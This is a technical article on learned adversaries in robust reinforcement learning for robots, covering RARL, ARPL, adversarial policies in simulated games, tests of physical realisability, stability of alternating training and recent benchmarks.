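# Physically realisable adversaries in robust reinforcement learning, and how they can be understood and checked

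## What the adversary does, and when its disturbances are physically realisable

Robust reinforcement learning trains controllers, mostly for robots and vehicles, to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. Many of its methods use an adversary, a second program that disturbs the controller during training and chooses the most harmful disturbances. It may push a simulated robot sideways, falsify its sensor readings or change the weight on its back. The idea comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs for the worst disturbance within stated limits. A simulator has few built-in limits, so an adversary can apply forces that no real wind, load or opponent could produce. When the adversary is a neural network, its designers often cannot explain why it pushes when it does.

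### Why controllers trained in simulation fail

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step the controller receives the state of the robot and its surroundings (joint angles and speeds, for instance), chooses an action such as a set of motor torques, and gets a numerical reward. The usual aim, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is to find the controller $\pi$ with the largest expected discounted reward:

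$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value of a state is the same sum counted from that state onwards, and the value function gives the value of every state. In papers, the controller is also called the policy, protagonist, actor, victim or agent.

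A robot that learns by trial and error falls often, so engineers do most of the training in a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues what simulators get wrong. Most simulators deliver motor torque instantly, while real motors lag. Few model the battery, whose voltage drops when the joints accelerate hard, which lowers the maximum torque. Real friction varies with speed, and a foot or finger sticks, slips and lets go in ways that simplified contact models miss. Real sensor noise depends on temperature and motion and persists from one reading to the next, but many simulators add plain Gaussian noise of fixed variance. On a real robot, messages between components can also arrive late or not at all.

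These errors add uncertainty and can also mislead training, which rewards any motion that works in the simulator, even one that works only because the simulator is wrong. A controller can therefore score very well by exploiting a fault in the contact model and then fail on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in one controller's score between the two. Engineers cannot eliminate the reality gap, but a controller that tolerates it can still perform well on a real robot. Robust training tries to produce that tolerance.

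### The zero-sum game

The adversary enters the training as a second player. At each step the controller picks its action $a_t$, the adversary picks a disturbance $w_t$, and the simulator computes the next state from both. Whatever the controller gains the adversary loses, which makes this a zero-sum game. Training looks for a solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\Big], \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t),\quad w_t = \mu(s_t) \in W$$

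where $\mu$ is the adversary and $W$ the disturbance set, meaning all the disturbances it may choose from. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one fixed controller, the minimisation finds the adversary that does it most harm, which game theorists call the best response. The maximisation then selects the controller whose worst case is least bad. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, write the same game in costs, so that their controller minimises and their adversary maximises.

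*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces the approach to a method that Morimoto and Doya published in 2005. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep networks, with a learned adversary that applies forces to simulated robots.

Training against pushes should also help with a sagging battery or a slippery floor, because a modelling error acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the real robot moves as the simulated robot would with an extra force at the foot, opposing its motion. A controller that withstands every disturbance in $W$ therefore also withstands every modelling error that some disturbance in $W$ can imitate. This protection is useful only if $W$ contains disturbances that imitate the errors that matter, and $W$ may also contain disturbances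 that imitate none of them.

Some limit on $W$ is unavoidable. Lee and Lee observe that an adversary that only maximises cost can raise it without limit by pushing harder, which ruins training. Classical robust control avoids this problem by judging a controller on its worst-case gain from disturbance to error, a ratio that does not automatically increase with a bigger push. Most learned adversaries instead have a maximum force.

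### Where disturbances enter

A disturbance channel is the place where a disturbance enters the loop between controller and robot. Five recur in this literature. Forces on the body come from a gust of wind or a shove. Actions are disturbed when the controller outputs a torque of ten newton-metres and a motor on a low battery delivers eight. Observations become inaccurate when a gyroscope drifts. Commands, such as the speed and direction that an operator sets for a walking robot, change abruptly when the operator yanks the joystick. Physical parameters change when someone puts a parcel on the robot's back.

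The channels differ in how a disturbance affects later states. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that a false sensor reading does not change the robot itself and affects the future only if it changes what the controller does. A controller can therefore learn to discount a bad sensor, but not a force, because a force changes the next state directly and, through it, every state that follows.

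One channel can also imitate another, but imperfectly. A force adversary can imitate a parcel only by constantly pressing down with the parcel's weight and resisting every acceleration in proportion to the parcel's mass. The game does not require it to do this consistently.

### Domain randomisation as the alternative

Domain randomisation is a simpler way to train a tolerant controller. The simulator draws physical parameters, noise and pushes at random during training, instead of having an adversary choose them. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two methods by their objectives. Randomisation maximises the average reward over the range of conditions, usually with every condition equally likely, whereas the zero-sum game against an adversary maximises the reward under the worst condition in that range.

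Suppose a walking robot falls only when a heavy load, a slippery floor and a slow motor coincide, and random draws produce that combination once in a thousand episodes. The falls barely lower the average score, so training does little to prevent them. An adversary choosing from the same three ranges would produce the combination in every episode until the controller coped with it. Many methods combine random draws with an adversary. Aljalbout and colleagues note that selecting the lowest-scoring conditions from a simulated batch already has much the same effect as an adversary.

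Randomisation has a practical record against which any adversary should be compared. Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to dexterous manipulation by robot hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing. It needs no second network, and it usually draws its parameters once per episode, so the simulated parcel keeps the same weight throughout. Its weakness, which adversarial training shares, is that its results depend on someone choosing sensible ranges.

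### Five tests of physical realisability

A sequence of disturbances is physically realisable if some real cause could produce it in the setting where the controller will work. A three-newton gust, for example, is realisable for a delivery drone but not for one that inspects shelves in a closed warehouse. The five tests below are a working list for comparing adversaries, not an established standard.

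1. Cause: something real acts through that channel. Wind presses on a drone's whole frame, but nothing in ordinary use pulls on one toe of a walking robot from mid-air.
2. Size: the cause can be that strong.
3. Rate: the cause can change that fast. A load may shift within a second, but it does not double and halve between one control step and the next.
4. Information: the cause could depend on the state in the way the adversary does. Wind does not vary with a robot's joint velocities. A hostile opponent can watch the robot and time a push, though with a human's reaction time and without access to the motor readings.
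5. Combination: disturbances that the adversary applies at the same moment can occur together.

Researchers have long paid attention to the size of disturbances, but much less to their other properties, such as how fast they change. *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, an early attempt by Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues at a "physically plausible threat model", required that a disturbed state remain a possible state of the robot. It also limited the size of disturbances by keeping parameters such as mass and friction between half and one and a half times their normal values. But its procedure could still draw new parameters at successive time steps, so a robot's mass might triple within a fraction of a second. Zouitine and colleagues describe the same freedom in the standard theory, with a pendulum whose mass and rod length the adversary can reset at each step, regardless of their previous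 values.

Information is the hardest of the five to judge. In the game that Pinto and colleagues set up, both players observe the full state, which is far more information than could influence a gust of wind. Some natural forces do follow the state closely, though. Friction depends on velocity and always opposes it, so an adversary that resists a joint's motion may be a fair model of a badly lubricated joint. One that pushes along the motion is not, since friction never adds energy. In a deterministic simulation, one can also record the forces that a state-reading adversary applied in a single run and replay them as a fixed signal, which wind could in principle produce by accident. A disturbance that fails on information is therefore improbable rather than impossible, since the accident would have to recur, with different timing, in every run. An engineer may still want to cover such a disturbance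 if they need a strict guarantee, but probably should not if they want a drone that flies well.

### One gust on a drone

For example, the designer of a one-kilogram drone whose controller acts a hundred times a second might allow the adversary a sideways force of up to 3 newtons and a modest rolling torque. The drag of wind on a body is $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho C A v^2$, where $\rho$ is the density of air, $C$ a drag coefficient, $A$ the area facing the wind and $v$ the wind's speed. With $C = 1$ and an area of 0.03 square metres, a wind of about 13 metres per second exerts the full 3 newtons, so the adversary's disturbances are realistic in both cause and size.

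Training then produces an adversary that always pushes with the full 3 newtons, left or right, in the direction the drone is drifting. Control engineers call this a bang-bang disturbance because it is always at one limit or the other. Every push is within the bound, but the sequence fails the three remaining tests.

The force changes too fast to be physically realisable. It reverses within one control step, so the wind would have to go from 13 metres per second in one direction to 13 in the other in a hundredth of a second.

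The disturbance is not physically realisable in the information it uses, because its reversals follow the drone's own velocity. Nearly all the harm comes from this. Suppose the drone rocks from side to side with a peak speed of one metre per second. A steady 3-newton force pushes along the motion for half of each cycle and against it for the other half, so it adds no energy over a full cycle. The adversary applies the same force but always along the motion, so it adds $3 \times 2/\pi$, or about 1.9 watts on average, much as well-timed pushes build up a child's swing.

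The adversary sets force and torque separately, so it can combine them in ways that real wind cannot. Wind from the right pushes the drone left and also rolls it, in a direction that depends on where the air strikes the frame. The adversary can pair that push to the left with the roll that wind from the left would cause.

The designer could address these problems by capping how much the force can change per step, hiding the drone's velocity from the adversary, and computing force and torque together from a single simulated wind. Lowering the force limit would not solve any of them.

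### Three meanings of understanding an adversary

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* that learned adversaries often lack interpretability and "may generate implausible disturbances". These are separate problems, and interpretability can mean at least three different things.

One way to understand an adversary is to describe its behaviour. For example, an engineer might plot the adversary's forces against the robot's gait and find that the forces come just as a foot lands. This helps with repairing the controller and can be done for any adversary, however opaque, but it only summarises the runs the engineer looked at.

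Another is derivation from a known rule. Hu and colleagues use no adversary network at all. They compute a value function $V$ from a simplified physical model in which high values are bad for the controller, and at each state $x$ they apply the disturbance that drives the value up fastest:

$$d^{*}(x) = \arg\max_{d}\; \nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x, u, d)$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state under the controller's action $u$ and the disturbance $d$. Anyone can ask why the adversary pushed left and get an answer in terms of the model. The answer is only as good as the model, however, and the rule takes the state $x$ as its input, so a perfectly explained disturbance may still fail on information.

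The most demanding is verification, which means showing that no other choice from the disturbance set would do more harm than the adversary's. Training a network cannot establish this. A learned adversary that topples the robot has found a real weakness, at least in the simulator, but if it fails, a better-trained one might succeed. The controller's score against a learned adversary is therefore only an upper bound on its true worst-case score. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the theory behind the rule above, does better where it is feasible. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) presents it as a formal verification method, since it computes a system's worst safety margin under the best control and the worst disturbance. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hu and colleagues put the practical limit of the numerical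 solvers at six variables, while a full model of a quadrotor drone has twelve. They add that neural approximations scale further but are hard to check for correctness.

### The cost of error in either direction

Guarding against disturbances that could never happen makes controllers too cautious. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example on a grid with one rewarded goal and several cells that end the run with a penalty. Under ordinary planning the controller goes to the goal, but when it plans against the worst case in a large disturbance set it avoids the route altogether, because the adversary could always force it into one of those cells somewhere along the way. Zouitine and colleagues attribute such caution to worst cases that may not occur in practice. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through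 Adversarial Attacks and Training*, if the set is extremely large, the controller can do no better than choose its actions at random, since no action is reliably better than another.

If the set of allowed disturbances is too narrow, the problem is harder to notice because the controller passes its tests. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a study of learned controllers for four-legged robots, found that standard tests were useful for large perturbations but "incapable of uncovering the subtle perturbations" that a learned adversary could find. Tests often miss failures because of timing. Schott and colleagues point out that an adversary that fixes the physical parameters once per episode creates more plausible conditions than one that acts at every step, but may overlook failures that need a disturbance at one precise moment. A walking robot will eventually meet such a disturbance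 by chance, for example by stepping on a loose stone with its weight on the wrong leg.

Picking one middling strength does not settle the matter either. Schott and colleagues took a trained controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and trained it further against sensor errors. Controllers trained against a single error strength did well at that strength but noticeably worse at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the strength at random gave broader robustness. The best results came from an adversary that adjusted its strength from state to state so that the controller could always obtain a set share of the reward at stake. The evidence covers only sensor errors on one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting. Adjusting the strength this way also keeps the task solvable without making the disturbances realistic. For example, this adversary would reduce its errors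 on a narrow bridge so that the controller could still cross, whereas a faulty sensor's errors would not shrink to allow that.

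## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: learned forces on simulated robots

Most later work on learned adversaries extends or tries to correct robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google published in March 2017. Their adversary applies forces at chosen points on the robot. The forces are otherwise limited only in size, and the researchers did not try to make them realistic. They wanted a controller that could handle masses and friction it had not encountered in training, and expected training against a learned adversary to produce one.

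### Training in turns

The controller and the adversary are separate networks of the same design, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and both start from random settings. Training then repeats two phases:

1. The adversary's network stays fixed. Both players act in the simulator for a batch of runs, and the training algorithm updates the controller to raise its reward. This repeats a set number of times.
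2. The controller's network stays fixed. Both players act again, and the same algorithm updates the adversary to lower the controller's reward.

Pinto and colleagues ran 100 such cycles for a pendulum and 500 for each of four other robots. They trained the networks with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change a network's behaviour.

Standard methods for such games solve for an equilibrium at every update, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Training the controller and the adversary in turns avoids this by using ordinary reinforcement learning for each. The adversary has to keep learning because a controller that always faced the same one could learn to withstand only its particular pushes.

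The force limit determines how pessimistic the training is. Pinto and colleagues set out to raise the average reward over the worst few per cent of cases, called the conditional value at risk. The adversary finds those cases, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller, worse share of cases. RARL becomes ordinary reinforcement learning if the limit is zero, and learning becomes unstable if it is very high. No formula converts newtons into a percentage, so the designer has to find a workable limit by trial and error.

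### "Super-powers" in simulation

The simplest adversary would choose from the same actions as the controller, which Pinto and colleagues compare to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred to give the adversary "super-powers", meaning ways to affect the robot that the controller lacks. Their examples are sudden changes of mass or friction, although their experiments used only forces. Such powers are easy to grant in a simulator, and they let the designer aim the adversary at the robot's weak points. On a one-legged hopper, for instance, the adversary applies forces to the foot, which alone supports the robot.

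The table lists where the adversary pushes on each robot. The scores are the rewards that each method's best controller earned when tested without an adversary, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Simulated robot | Adversary's forces | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Two-dimensional force on the centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Two-dimensional forces on the torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
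| Swimmer (three links in a viscous fluid) | Three-dimensional force on the centre | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Two-dimensional force on the foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Two-dimensional forces on both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

This adversary is guaranteed to pass only one of the five tests of physical realisability, the one on size, and only if the designer picks a sensible limit. It reads the full state, it can reverse a force from one step to the next, and on Walker2d it can pull the two feet in opposite directions at once.

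### What the experiments measured

For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers from different random starts and compared them with controllers that TRPO trained without an adversary. They needed many runs because results vary widely. On Walker2d, only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produces a stable walk.

Averaged over the 50 runs, RARL scored higher than TRPO on all four of the harder tasks, even with no disturbance in the test. Its best controllers beat TRPO's best by about 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, but scored about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL's advantage on Hopper was that it produced fewer bad controllers, and its scores varied much less from run to run.

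Two further tests measured robustness. In the first, Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished controller. RARL's controllers held up better, as expected, since they had trained against similar adversaries. In the second, they removed the adversary and changed the robot's mass, the floor's friction or both. RARL's controllers kept more of their reward, including on most combinations of mass and friction for Hopper and HalfCheetah. The second test is stronger evidence because mass and friction had stayed fixed during training.

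The experiments omit an important comparison with controllers trained under random forces of the same size, which might have done as well. The TRPO controllers trained with no pushes at all, so the results cannot separate the benefit of having an adversary choose the pushes from the benefit of being pushed. Pinto and colleagues also did not compare RARL with domain randomisation or test it on a physical robot.

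### Are modelling errors really forces?

The tests with changed mass and friction bear on the paper's central argument, that modelling errors act like extra forces. Suppose the simulator computes the next state as $f(s, a, w)$ from the state, the controller's action and the disturbance, while the real robot moves to $f_{\text{real}}(s, a)$. A disturbance stands for the error if

$$f(s, a, w) = f_{\text{real}}(s, a)$$

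The adversary must be able to apply that $w$ with the right strength and at the right point on the body. The $w$ it needs also changes with the state and the action. Two examples show how demanding this is.

Suppose a robot has a one-kilogram payload bolted to its torso, and the simulator leaves it out. While the torso accelerates upwards at 2 m/s², the payload presses down on it with $1 \times (9.8 + 2) = 11.8$ newtons. The force is 9.8 newtons at rest and zero in free fall. RARL's adversary for HalfCheetah can push on the torso, so it could reproduce these forces. The adversary for Hopper can push only on the foot, so it cannot imitate a heavier torso. When the foot is on the ground, the floor supports any downward push on it, and the leg carries no extra load.

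Yet RARL's Hopper controllers tolerated a heavier or lighter torso better than TRPO's did. Imitation cannot explain this. The experiments do not settle the cause, but a likelier explanation is that constant disturbance produced a gait with more margin for error, which would help against many faults at once. If so, the argument about forces is not the main reason the method works, and realism may matter less for this benefit than expected.

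For the second illustration, suppose a foot slides while pressing on the floor with 30 newtons. The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 and applies 24 newtons of friction, but the real floor has a coefficient of 0.5 and supplies only 15. An adversary can model the more slippery real floor by pushing the foot with 9 newtons in the direction it slides, to cancel the excess friction. The force needed shrinks as weight comes off the foot and is zero once the foot leaves the ground. Friction requires contact and can only oppose sliding, so a force on a foot in the air cannot represent an error in friction.

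A horizontal force on an airborne robot cannot represent most modelling errors. In flight, a robot's horizontal momentum stays the same whatever is wrong with its motors, joints or masses, and only something outside it, such as wind or an obstacle, can change it. Pinto and colleagues' own example places the extra friction force "at contact points against the direction of motion", but their adversary's forces are not restricted in this way.

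Later evidence on transfer from forces to other errors is mixed. Lee and Lee designed a force adversary with less incentive to push hard, trained controllers against it, and then changed the masses. Their controllers performed best of the methods compared in eight of nine mass combinations on a double pendulum, but the advantage was smaller on a single pendulum.

### Early attempts to interpret the adversary

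Pinto and colleagues also asked whether people could understand what the adversary had learned. They drew its forces as arrows on a few still frames of the pendulum and the hopper.

When the cart is still and the pole already leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of the cart's motion. The cart must then speed up to stay under the pole, and it may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the controller could restore balance by slowing the cart.

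On the hopper, the adversary pushes horizontally against the motion while the foot is in the air. When the foot is on the ground, the adversary pushes upwards, which reduces friction by taking weight off the foot. Only the upward push could stand for a slippery floor. Pictures of these forces are therefore useful for judging realism, although Pinto and colleagues used them only to check the adversary against human intuition.

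This describes the adversary's behaviour, which is interpretation in the weakest of the three senses. It covers a handful of frames from two robots, and the explanations came after the fact. Pinto and colleagues did not count how often the adversary followed these patterns, and they showed no forces for the other three robots.

### Plausible perturbations without an adversary network

The method that Mandlekar and colleagues published from Stanford in the same year, adversarially robust policy learning (ARPL), has no adversary network. It computes each disturbance from the controller itself:

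$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \nabla_s \lVert \bar{a}(s) \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{a}(s)$ is the controller's average action in state $s$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the disturbance. The disturbance moves the state in the direction that makes the controller act most forcefully, since large actions can lead to instability. The same rule can alter sensor readings or physical parameters. Disturbances occur at random steps, and more often as training goes on.

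ARPL chooses disturbances by a known rule, so anyone can explain why it chose a particular one. But the explanation is about the controller's network, not about wind, loads or floors. The disturbances are also only partly plausible, because the jump into a state may be impossible even when the resulting state is possible. For example, ARPL can shift a joint angle between two steps without any force moving the joint.

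The ARPL experiments, unlike those in the RARL study, include controllers trained on random perturbations. On the pendulum, with disturbances to the state, adversarial training gave much better resistance to random noise than random training did, but the randomly trained controller did better when adversarial disturbances came more often than in training. With disturbances to mass and friction, both kinds of controller were robust, and Mandlekar and colleagues concluded that it was "not clear" whether adversarial training brought substantial benefits. For each kind, they trained 15 controllers and kept the one with the best learning curve, because many of the others performed poorly. Keeping only the best controller hides the failure rate, which the 50 runs in the RARL study were designed to show. Like the RARL study, the ARPL study left tests on a physical robot for later.

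### Instability in a system with one state variable

Training in turns can fail even on very simple systems. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), applied RARL's loop to linear systems with quadratic costs, for which control engineers can compute the right answer. In one dimension, the state changes as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t$$

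and each step costs $Q x_t^2 + R_u u_t^2 - R_w w_t^2$. The last term charges the adversary for force and replaces a hard limit. Both players respond in proportion to the state, with $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, so training only has to tune the two numbers $K$ and $L$. At each step the state is multiplied by $a = A - BK - CL$. It dies away if $a$ lies between −1 and 1. In that case, the total cost from a starting state $x_0$ is

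$$x_0^2\; \frac{Q + R_u K^2 - R_w L^2}{1 - a^2}$$

Their example has $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$, $C = -0.15$, $Q = R_u = 1$ and $R_w = 2.0736$. The equilibrium is at $K \approx -5.50$ and $L \approx 0.88$.

Training starts at $K = -4.6$ and $L = 0$, where $a = 0.63$ and the system is stable. The adversary moves first. Raising $L$ raises $a$, which reaches 1 at $L \approx 2.47$. The denominator is then zero while the numerator is still about 9.5, so the cost grows without limit as $L$ approaches this value. The adversary therefore has no best response, and its updates make the system unstable. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened even with extremely small steps.

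Starting with a more robust controller does not prevent every failure. From $K = -6.6$, the adversary has a best response at $L \approx -2.56$. But optimising the controller against that fixed adversary moves $K$ towards −2.92, where $a$ is again 1. This time the numerator is negative, about −4, because the penalty on the adversary's force outweighs the other costs. The controller's cost therefore falls without limit as the system approaches instability. As the state grows, the fixed adversary pushes harder, which increases the penalty subtracted from the controller's cost.

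These failures occur even with exact gradients, so they do not come from noisy data or badly trained networks. To avoid them, the designer starts with a controller whose worst-case gain from disturbance to cost is below a set level, then lets the adversary reach its best response before each small update of the controller. Zhang and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to the equilibrium. In the example above, a better starting controller was enough to make simple alternation, with one update each, converge quickly.

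The result shows that alternating updates do not inherently tend toward the robust controller, and that the starting point and the number of updates per turn can determine the outcome. It does not carry over directly to RARL's robots, because their dynamics are far from linear. Their adversaries also have a maximum force and their runs have a fixed maximum length, so no cost can become infinite.

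### RARL in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

For years, there was no common test of how much RARL helped. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) still complained that researchers evaluated robust methods in "one-off environments". In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) had tested several controllers on a simulated cart and pole. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm with no adversary, was the most robust overall, and RARL was among the next best. RARL had no significant advantage under random forces on the pole. However, none of the test disturbances responded to the controller, so the comparison did not measure worst-case performance, which RARL is designed to improve.

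The 2017 set-up is still in use. In *UACER* (2025), both players still observe the full state and the adversary still applies bounded forces. *UACER* tunes the force for each task and caps it "to prevent catastrophic policy collapse". In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues call RARL a "dominant paradigm", but when they plotted the states that a simulated walker visited during training, they found many with a low torso, a poor upright posture and almost no forward speed. The adversary kept knocking the walker into positions from which it could not recover, and the controller learned little there. Lee and Lee add that the adversary can learn faster than the controller. Several later methods restrain the adversary with penalties on force or on pushing a robot that is already falling. RARL is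 also used as a baseline beyond these standard tasks, for example by Hu and colleagues on a quadrotor and wheeled robots.

The broadest recent comparison is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of 17 robust algorithms with 273 test conditions. It includes two versions of RARL, one built on PPO and one on TRPO. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the adversary pushes at the same points as in 2017, with at most 5 newtons of force, roughly the weight of half a kilogram.

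Chen and colleagues score controllers on a scale where, for these three robots, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. Methods that disturb the simulated environment during training scored 6.6 points higher on average than the same algorithms without the disturbances (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6). This average pools RARL with domain randomisation, so it does not isolate the adversary's contribution. Across the whole library, robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but only 5.1 under the most severe.

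Domain randomisation built on soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, did best when the robot's dynamics changed. The test conditions partly favoured it, because three of the five dynamics tests on Hopper changed the strength of the motors, which domain randomisation had already varied by up to 10% in training. RARL had trained only with small pushes on the foot, so it relied on that training transferring to changes in motor strength. A fourth test pushed the torso with 60 newtons, twelve times the force RARL's adversary could apply. The two methods also used different underlying algorithms, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

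## Adversarial policies: an opponent that can only move its own body

No object in the simulated world produces the forces that RARL's adversary applies. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, May 2019) instead has the adversary control a second simulated robot in the same arena as the controller's robot. It can do harm only by touching the other robot or by being seen in a particular posture. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car. Pedestrians and other drivers can change what its camera records by moving, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

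An adversary that can only move its own body automatically passes most of the tests of physical realisability. Its simulated motors limit how hard and how fast it can move, and its limbs can only form postures that are possible for one body, so the designer doesn't need to set separate limits on size, rate or combination. These limits are only as realistic as the simulated body, which is a simplified figure with idealised motors. It is less clear whether the adversary passes the information test, because it observes the exact positions of the other robot's joints, which a real opponent would have to estimate by looking.

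### Training against a frozen controller

The controllers came from OpenAI, where researchers had trained them by self-play. Two players learn together, each facing randomly chosen earlier versions of the other, in this case for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Each player observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

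- You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend: a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- Sumo Humans: two humanoids in a round arena, where the last one standing wins.
- Sumo Ants: the same contest between four-legged robots.

RARL trains both players in turns. Gleave and colleagues trained only the adversary and never updated the controller, which turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. From the adversary's side, the controller is part of the surroundings, like the floor:

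$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Here $T$ is the simulator, $w_t$ the adversary's motor commands and $\pi$ the fixed controller. Because the controller is fixed, training searches for a best response to it. The adversary cannot see inside the controller's network, and it receives a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Its training with PPO took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the controller, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

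A frozen controller is a realistic target, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a network and then stop changing it. Unlimited practice against the controller is a stronger assumption, realistic for an attacker who can buy the same robot or download the same network but not for one who meets the robot only once.

### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the blocker that had trained alongside the runner. It fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground, and Gleave (2020) notes in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that it never touched the kicker.

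If the runner and its usual blocker had been at an equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner. The adversarial blocker won 86%, so self-play had not reached an equilibrium, although it had produced a runner that looked competent against every normal opponent.

To test whether any strange opponent would have confused the runner, Gleave and colleagues tried one that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, so strangeness alone was harmless there. But they won 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, so some of the adversary's wins in that game are probably kicks that would have missed anyway.

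Lying down loses immediately in Sumo Humans, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One controller fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than the best normal opponents did. The rules also helped the adversary, because Gleave and colleagues gave a loss to any player that fell before its opponent had touched it, which is only a draw in OpenAI's version.

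### Blinding the controller

The runner might have fallen because of something physical that was not obvious in the videos. To test this, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a constant value typical of the start of a game. Nothing else changed, so the adversary could still get in the way.

In You Shall Not Pass, the masked runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. Against the normal blocker, it lost 78% of games, up from 47% before masking, as one would expect of a player that cannot see its opponent. The adversary's advantage therefore came almost entirely from its effect on the runner's observations. The other games showed a similar trend, though less clearly.

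This makes the adversary an unusual kind of disturbance to observations, because the runner's reading of its posture was accurate, unlike the reading from a faulty gyroscope. The runner failed with this accurate information and recovered when it was replaced with false information. A designer who limited the adversary to plausible sensor errors would not have found this weakness.

The four win rates also form a loop. The adversary beats the runner (86%), the runner narrowly beats the normal blocker (53%), the normal blocker beats the masked runner (78%), and the masked runner beats the adversary (99%). Self-play works best when players can be ranked from weak to strong, so that beating the latest opponent implies beating the earlier ones. These players can't be ranked that way, and a controller can improve against its training partner for hundreds of millions of steps without becoming safer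 against other opponents.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a controller is easier to confuse when the adversary can alter more of its inputs. Their evidence is that the adversary did much worse in Sumo Ants, where its joint positions make up 15 of the controller's inputs, than in Sumo Humans, where they make up 24. But the robots in Sumo Ants have four legs, which makes them harder to topple than humanoids whatever they observe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

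### What the controller's activations explain

Watching the adversary's postures doesn't explain why a runner would fall when it sees them. To find the reason, Gleave and colleagues examined the controller's activations, which are the numbers its network computes between input and output. They recorded 128 of these at each time step.

They first fitted a Gaussian mixture model with 20 clusters to activations from games against one normal opponent. This kind of model describes a cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters and can estimate how likely a new point is. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely under the model, and those from games against the random opponent were only slightly more likely. The model rated most activations from games against other normal opponents as ordinary.

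Gleave and colleagues also used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours together. In one kicker's map, the points for the adversary, the random opponent and a normal opponent occupied separate regions, and the adversary's points were the most spread out. The separation agrees with the mixture model. The spread is weaker evidence, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve how dense the points are, and the researchers chose the map's main setting to make the picture clear.

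Both methods indicate that the adversary puts the network into a condition that was rare in training. This cannot fully explain the adversary's wins, because the random opponent produced almost equally unusual activations and hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary must have found particular unusual inputs that lead to bad actions. Neither method identifies those inputs, so an engineer still could not tell which feature of the adversary's posture matters, or which of the runner's joints responds wrongly to it. A low likelihood would also be an unreliable way to detect an adversary, because unfamiliar normal opponents in Sumo Humans scored as low as the random one.

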